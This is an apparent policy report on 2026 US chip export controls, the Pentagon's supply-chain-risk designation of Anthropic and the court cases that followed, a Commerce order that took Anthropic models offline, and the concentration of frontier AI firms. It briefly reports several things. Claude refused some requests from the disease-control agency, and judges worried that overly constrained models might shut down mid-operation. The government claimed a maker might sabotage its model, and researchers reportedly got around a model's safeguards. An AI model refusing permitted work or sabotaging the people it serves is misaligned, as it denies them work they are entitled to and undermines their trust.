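The government takes 25% of these sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications, so officials collect the money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. The government therefore earns money from sales that it is supposed to judge for security risks. Congress has not voted to approve this arrangement, and it did not vote on any of the reversals of 2025.

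The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chip sellers and data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if the chips will supply companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, with more computing power than about 760 H200 chips provide. Data centres that already serve such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing access to American chips. Software that recommends products or posts is exempt. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

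Congress may soon write some of the policy itself. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes an AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, and a Chip Security Act, which would make companies track the chips. A third bill, the Match Act, would press allies to match American controls on chip-making equipment. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The three bills, which were not yet law on 5 December, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. A ban written by Congress would be harder for a president to trade away in negotiations with Beijing, which would help accountability but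 leave the president with less to offer.

### What the success figures measure

Anthropic's evidence for the controls includes a forecast that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecast is by McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and wants to keep the controls. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, double McGuire's median assumption. His median forecast is lower, at under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

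Epoch AI reached a similar result by a different method. It estimated how many chips Huawei could equip with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip quickly, or with slower substitutes. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, in 2026, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

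Both studies compare two companies, so they don't measure the gap between two countries. They leave out Google's chips on the American side and imported, smuggled and rented chips on the Chinese side. Anthropic also cites a gap in compute of about 11 to one, which it attributes only to "one study". That figure is a forecast of the gap if Washington tightened the controls, so it can't be evidence of what the controls had already achieved.

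Estimates of the national gap vary widely because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips without adjusting for quality, while IFP counts only new production.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips in each country, end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| IFP | Compute made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21–49 to 1 |
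| IFP | The same, with unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2–6.7 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | All compute available in 2027, looser policy | 7 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | All compute available in 2027, strict enforcement | 12 to 1 |

Not all of this advantage is due to the controls. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories lack money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend so little because they can't buy the chips. Both explanations are probably partly right, since a start-up can lack money even when chips are for sale.

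The strongest evidence that the controls work is Huawei's trouble making better chips. Its main chip for 2026 has less processing power than its best chip of 2025. McGuire suspects that most of the older chips contained parts that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made illicitly. Huawei now depends more on Chinese factories, which can't buy the most advanced equipment. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei shrank the new chip's processors so that fewer would come out defective. Huawei has growing sales and strong government support, so it would hardly have chosen a weaker chip if it could have made a better one.

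### Leaks and substitutes

The nearly three million TSMC parts also show how much can get past the controls. Anthropic notes that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

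Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, because until November the law covered their sale but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese developers also copied the answers of American models, which lets a laboratory benefit from American computing power without owning chips. Export controls on hardware do little to prevent such copying, although it also takes some compute.

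Anthropic treats these leaks as loopholes to close, and the effort Chinese companies put into evading the controls suggests that they need the chips. But if every restriction leads to a new workaround, the government will have to keep extending its controls to more customers, countries and uses, and each extension gives officials more discretion.

China is also replacing American chips with its own. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to build competitive AI systems "is a fact", but this is weak evidence by itself because Nvidia wants to sell to China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a more independent source, estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of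 AI processors a year if they made nothing else. But processors also need memory, and Epoch AI expects a memory shortage to hold Huawei back until about 2028.

It matters whether the controls speed up this replacement, as illustrated by Rhodium's forecasts of the American advantage in compute in 2030 under two policies.

| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | It grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
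| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement is better for the American lead. But if strict enforcement itself causes the fast growth, the American advantage in 2030 is five to one under either policy, and the controls help only in the years before then. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls. This makes a complete reversal unlikely, but Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia now have much more reason to buy from Huawei. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who say that demand for affordable AI services in China could also speed up the shift to domestic chips.

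Jeffrey Ding's objection in ChinAI is about timing. A few years of advantage could be worth a stronger Chinese chip industry later if AI transforms national power by 2028, but if that takes ten years or more, the United States may have used up its leverage too early. The rapid progress of 2026 supports the shorter timetable for building capable models, though widespread use across an economy could still take much longer.

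### Countries without a vote

The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think companies there are likely to pass them on to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale. A Brazilian company therefore needs US permission to buy the chips for a large data centre in Brazil, while an American competitor building there does not. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

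Brazil and Indonesia are two of the world's largest democracies. Their citizens can send comments on US export controls to the Commerce Department, but can't vote out the officials responsible. Most countries' trade policies affect foreigners who have no vote on them, and the US has a legitimate interest in where its chips go. But this lack of accountability is awkward for a policy justified as a defense of self-government, especially when it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

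During the Cold War, American allies had more say. From 1950 to 1994 the United States coordinated its controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee that met in Paris and had 17 members by the end. CoCom had no treaty. Its members agreed unanimously on a list of restricted goods, and each government enforced the list under its own law. Members could also act against American wishes, as Britain did in 1957 when it stopped applying stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union. Most of the others followed.

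Companies evaded CoCom's controls too. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and the Norwegian company Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom was also slow because its decisions had to be unanimous, and a similar committee today might have taken years to agree on the data-centre rule. The United States avoids that delay by applying its own law to chips made abroad with American technology. Allies still have some influence, since their protests helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule, but they have to lobby against rules they could have vetoed in CoCom.

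Other governments' responses can also weaken the controls. Beijing called the chip measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If countries such as Brazil and Malaysia decide that American chips come with too many conditions, they may buy from Huawei once it has chips to spare.

### What would show that controls buy time

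A gap in compute isn't the same as a lead in months, but there is a rough way to convert one into the other. McGuire reports that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. If one country has k times less compute than another, and its largest runs are smaller in the same proportion, it will match today's leading run after

12 × ln k / ln 4.2 months.

Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the gap from 6:1 to 12:1, which would lengthen the lead from 15 months to about 21.

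This is probably too high. With a gap of about six to one, China should be 15 months behind, but estimates for late 2026 range from two to about eight months. Chinese laboratories evidently make up much of the difference by copying, by finding more efficient methods or by using most of their chips for one important model. If they offset the same share of a larger gap, strict enforcement would add only about one to three months to China's lag. That is substantial compared with a lead of a few months, but far short of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario.

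The November rule could test this, because Chinese companies differ in how much they relied on rented chips abroad. If the rule works, models from the companies that relied on them most should fall further behind American models after February 2027 than models from companies that trained mainly on chips in China. If both groups fall behind equally, the cause is more likely to be the crackdown on copying or faster progress in the United States. Analysts would need to measure the lag in the same way across several releases.

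Judging export controls by how far the best Chinese model lags could also miss an important effect. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a shortage of chips constrains a whole industry more than it constrains any single training run. China might still train an excellent model but be unable to run enough copies for its companies, its armed forces or foreign customers. This shortage would show up in prices, waiting times and limits on use sooner than in test scores.

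Unexpectedly fast progress at Chinese memory factories would be evidence against the controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-to-1 in 2026 to 11-to-1 in 2028. If Chinese companies close the gap much faster, the controls may be gaining months now but creating a stronger rival later. CSIS complains that Washington has never defined success clearly enough to judge whether the controls are working. Commerce could correct this before the February deadline by publishing how many months it expects the rule to gain and which results would lead it to repeal the rule.

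## Emergency orders against AI companies

The Commerce Department did not need a new law for its November chip rule because Congress had given it broad powers in 2018. Presidents who believe they face an emergency have sometimes acted without a law giving them the power to do so. The leading American case on when a president may do this arose during the Korean War.

On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman said a stoppage would endanger the soldiers in Korea. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the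 seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes and had decided against it. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

### Three levels of presidential power

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more than Black's. Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general and had defended the seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941, so he knew the case for executive power well. He described three levels:

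1. The president acts with the express or implied approval of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest, because it includes everything that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends more on events than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution grants a power that Congress cannot limit.

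Jackson put the steel seizure at the third level because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and Truman had not used them. He wrote that being commander in chief of the armed forces did not make Truman "Commander-in-Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". Jackson also distrusted claims of emergency. He thought the framers of the Constitution had probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

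The Supreme Court adopted Justice Jackson's approach in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), but added that real cases fall along a spectrum and that long silence from Congress can count as consent. A president can therefore pass the test more easily when Congress avoids a subject.

Jackson's test covers only the division of power between the president and Congress. A president with clear approval from Congress can still violate a citizen's rights, such as freedom of speech.

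### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Under the Act, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before any others, can direct scarce materials to defence, and can help pay for new factories. The "DX rating" that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI supplies is the highest priority under this system. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions for doing so. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Most of the Act's remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done dozens of times.

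In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their largest training runs, a requirement that Trump cancelled in January 2025. A year later Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act much more intrusively, to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without its usual restrictions.

It isn't clear that the Act allows this. Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale or wants something the company doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that the priority system would be useless if suppliers could write terms that defeated it. No court had to decide, because Hegseth punished the company instead.

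### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what went wrong.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits on military use. Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company said Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

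Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

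Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, a label that bars a supplier from defence work on security grounds. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to do business with Anthropic.

The formal justification came afterwards. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael had finished the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

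Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. Congress passed the first law in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks, according to Lawfare. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has similar language but refers to "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2011 law before Lin in San Francisco and the one under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both cases on 9 March.

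On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the 2011 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the 2018 designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a military conflict.

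### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's strongest argument appeals to democracy. Hegseth said the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget, but neither can remove Anthropic's directors. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses of its products, military policy would depend partly on which companies won the contracts.

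The argument is also practical, since officers in combat could hardly wait for a supplier's approval. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), writing for a pro-Trump think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty for commanders.

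This is a good reason to buy AI from another company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and as Lawfare points out, the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a supplier. But this is a much weaker reason to ban Claude from the federal housing agency, or to forbid an aircraft maker from using Claude in its civilian business.

The argument also equates the executive with the whole elected government. Congress has not decided whether the military may use AI to analyse Americans' movements or messages in bulk. Where the law doesn't address a use, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the tools. Anthropic's limits were a poor substitute for a law, but without them there may be no limit on this kind of analysis.

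Anthropic had less control than a veto would have given it. Lin found that its limits were purely contractual. The company could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. This weakens Hegseth's complaint, but it also means the limits gave citizens little protection from an official willing to break the contract.

### Two courts, two answers

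On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

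The government had also changed its explanation. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he had dropped this claim, and the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

Hegseth had skipped safeguards that Congress and the Pentagon had put in place for such decisions. The 2011 law requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered any. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while he was negotiating the contract.

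On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2018 designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the judges read the law in opposite ways. The law covers attempts to sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority held that "manipulate" can simply mean control and "deny" can mean decline to allow, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant hostile acts "carried out through deceptive means", and warned that a contractor could now be treated as a security risk for openly enforcing its licence.

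These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because an American company with a top-secret clearance is hard to describe as "an adversary" but is certainly "any person". They do conflict over free speech, since Lin found unlawful retaliation and the D.C. Circuit majority rejected the same accusation.

Henderson's reading of the law seems better, since the words around "manipulate" describe sabotage and malicious tampering. But the majority had a serious worry. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. A model can fail its user without its maker ordering it to. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the government's disease-control agency, which was using the commercial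 version rather than the one built for national security work.

A general fear of unpredictable AI can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, though. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That description also fits the models that the Pentagon kept.

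On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the 2018 designation keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

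### The letter of 12 June

While both cases were under way, the Commerce Department also acted against Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

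*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble before the letter. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but also develops its own AI models.

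The two sides disagree about how dangerous the weakness was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the models could have helped someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein, a law professor who had supported Anthropic in the Pentagon case, called the facts "murky".

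If Sacks was right, the government had good reason to act that evening. Hackers could do great damage over a weekend, and the executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier offered only voluntary reviews. But Lutnick's order was poorly suited to that danger. It would have let every American keep using the models if Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, even though an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

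Lutnick probably used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that a particular activity needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent chip companies such letters about Chinese buyers that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. Commerce doesn't publish the letters, partly because they concern particular customers and often come before a public rule. The June order concerned all foreigners, and no export control had previously applied to the models.

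### Whether using a model is an export

A foreigner who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model stays on a server, so it is unclear what Anthropic would be exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

Export law is best suited to the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

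Commerce could instead treat dangerous answers as exports. The regulations cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some hacking tools. The government could then restrict answers that help with an attack, but it could justify blocking harmless answers, such as recipes or translations, only if Anthropic's filters could not separate them from dangerous ones.

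The broadest theory, that all foreign use of the model is an export, has the least support. Commerce had not traditionally applied export controls to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. This suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it, but legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

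On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority". The case is hard to win because court review of export controls is limited. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered a Chinese company's claim that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers, but said that such a claim could succeed only if the violation was clear.

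Anthropic had a reason to leave the lawsuit to someone else. It needed a department's permission to reopen its main product, so it had more to gain from negotiating than from suing.

### Applying Jackson's test

Jackson wrote about presidents, but his levels are also useful for judging officials who act for one. The table applies them to each measure.

| Measure | Jackson's level | Result by early December 2026 |
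|---|---|---|
| Truman's seizure of the steel mills | Third | The Supreme Court stopped it after 55 days |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic | First if the Act covers it; otherwise probably third | Hegseth did not carry it out |
| Trump's ban across the government | Second, or third if it conflicts with purchasing laws | Lin blocked it as retaliation |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Third | Lin blocked it |
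| Designation under the 2011 law | First if Anthropic is "an adversary"; otherwise third | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | First on the majority's reading; third on Henderson's | In force, with a rehearing request pending |
| Order on access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | First if using a model is an export; otherwise second at best | Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days |

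Hegseth's order to contractors is the clearest failure. Congress had specified which suppliers the secretary could exclude and from which systems, and the law did not let him cut a company off from its private customers.

Trump's ban shows a limit of the test. Anthropic cited *Youngstown* to argue that he had no authority for the ban, but Lin rejected the argument because the company had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. Under a 1994 Supreme Court ruling, a claim that a president has gone beyond a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. The ban failed because of its motive, so it might have been harder to stop if the president had not insulted the company first.

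For most of the other measures, the level depends on what a few words in a statute mean. Truman's lawyers hardly relied on a statute, but Congress has since passed many broad security laws, so officials can usually find one that arguably fits. Jackson's test still stops a president who claims a power merely from holding the office, but it protects much less against an official who stretches a statute, especially when judges defer to the executive on national security.

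Truman also took more than the Pentagon did. He seized private property, whereas a government that refuses to buy something is normally making a choice open to any customer. That difference helps explain why the Supreme Court struck down the steel seizure despite a war, while the D.C. Circuit gave war heavy weight in April. Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms was much closer to Truman's seizure.

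Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by requiring hostile intent for a supply chain designation and saying whether using a model counts as an export. Jackson would probably have agreed, since he warned that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

### How quickly the checks worked

Lin suspended the wider bans 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. This was fast for a court, but contractors had already started to drop Anthropic, and more than 100 of its business customers had asked how the bans would affect them. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers then told Lin that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other work, which was a much narrower rule than the one Hegseth had announced. An official can therefore do much of the damage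 with a social media post before any lawyer has to justify the order.

The 2018 designation has lasted more than nine months without a final court ruling. The Supreme Court decided the steel case in less than a quarter of that time.

The June order ended before a court was likely to rule on it. Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that pace, a judge in Legion's case would have ruled on 10 July, ten days after Fable 5 came back. American courts sometimes decide a case after an order has ended, if such orders are too short to challenge in time and the same person is likely to face another. Otherwise, officials could avoid review by keeping each order short.

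Congress was slow to react. The 2011 law required Hegseth to notify several committees, but he didn't say in his letters what milder measures he had considered, and the committees didn't ask for more information. In June a congressman's office posted a letter to the Commerce Department about the new controls. The letter was dated six days after the order.

Lawsuits did more than Congress to inform the public. They revealed Michael's memorandum, his emails to Amodei and his changing explanations. Even Anthropic did not receive the full determination behind the 2018 designation until 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

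Much less is known about the June order. Bloomberg obtained the letter and reported its contents on 16 June, but Commerce had not published it by late July. The public had not seen the technical evidence or learned whether anyone independent had confirmed it. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Just Security suggested that, without revealing the method, Commerce could have disclosed the general threat, the repairs it wanted and whether other companies faced the same rule.

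Anthropic had asked for stronger security powers before the government used such powers against the company. It had pressed for tighter export controls on China, a policy Commerce had often enforced with "is informed" letters. Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had proposed letting the government block dangerous models. He also wanted third-party assessments and protection from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". As far as the public knows, the June order came with neither. His proposal may still be right, but a company that asks for a new government power should expect that officials who dislike the company will one day hold that power.

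### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser draws a different lesson from the shutdown. He thinks the government lacked a trusted way to test a security claim and choose a proportionate remedy, so its only options were closed-door pressure and an emergency export control. He proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, enough staff and money, and safeguards against industry influence. Allied countries could eventually recognise one another's reviews. The same process would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and any other developer whose models raise similar questions.

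Rasser expects the objection that companies would capture the agency or that politicians would misuse it. He answers that this danger is already worse without an agency. In June, one company's private claim about another reached a cabinet secretary and led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day. His argument doesn't depend on whether the government acted out of revenge or whether Anthropic was right about the weakness, because even a sound technical finding needs a process that other people can check.

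The proposal would have helped more with the June decision than with the Pentagon dispute. An agency could have repeated Amazon's test and compared Fable 5 with its rivals. It might then have ordered a repair within a few days, or restricted only the dangerous uses. A conflict over the terms of a military contract would probably be outside the agency's remit.

The three bills before Congress would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter. The commerce secretary would have less control over a separate agency, but the president might not, because the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to remove the heads of independent agencies.

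A new law would also move emergency orders firmly to Jackson's first level, where courts are least likely to stop them, so the law itself has to set the limits. Congress could require the agency to give the company written reasons within two days, apply one published standard to every developer and have an outside laboratory repeat the test. An order could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under these rules the government could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to show its evidence to a judge or let the models return.

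## Dependence on a few firms

When the June letter took Anthropic's two newest models offline, customers had few equally capable alternatives, since by Gul's count only three firms lead the American frontier. Some supporters of a national lead in AI think this concentration is unavoidable, because only very large companies can pay to develop the best models. If they are right, the country can't have the lead without losing some accountability.

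### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
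| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute, which implies a world total of about 12 to 17 million. The five developers therefore used about a third to a half of the total, and probably less than half.

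Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, so it depends on a competitor for chips.

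All Chinese companies together own just over 5%. Five companies therefore hold most of the American advantage in compute, but the country doesn't necessarily need so few companies to hold it. The national total would be the same if 20 American companies owned those chips, and a developer can rent enough for a large training run without owning any.

### Why the frontier concentrates

The main cause is the cost of staying at the frontier. Suppose the whole market earns R a year after the cost of serving customers, and each developer has to spend F a year on research and training. If the developers share the market equally, it can support at most

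R / F

of them. With R at $200 billion and F at $40 billion, figures invented for illustration, there is room for five. If R doubles while F triples, there is room for only three. Investors can keep more companies going for a time, but they expect a profit eventually.

Actual costs have risen about this fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. About half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and a new competitor would have to match much of that before it had any customers.

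Skilled people are scarce too. Karpf mentions Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000, while its competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. Universities and government agencies can't pay nearly as much.

These costs apply much more to the newest models than to AI in general. Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and GPT-4 was the best model in the world in 2023. A country that mainly wants good AI for its hospitals and factories can therefore have many suppliers. The number falls to a handful only in the contest for the very best model.

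Race policy further reduces the number of competing firms. A government that thinks it has only months will buy from whoever already has the best model. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). That July, Trump ordered faster federal permits for AI data centres, but only for those needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, which is more than most start-ups or universities can use. Guarded buildings and staff with security clearances cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Companies inside a closed security arrangement, such as the one the NSA wanted for codebreaking research, also learn things that a future competitor can't.

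A government that wants a lead could still do most of this differently. It could reserve some contracts for smaller developers, lower the threshold for permits, or build secure sites that several companies share.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Large companies and their investors can also try to choose the politicians who oversee them. In the 2026 midterms they did this mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

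The money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had campaigned against California's safety bill, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

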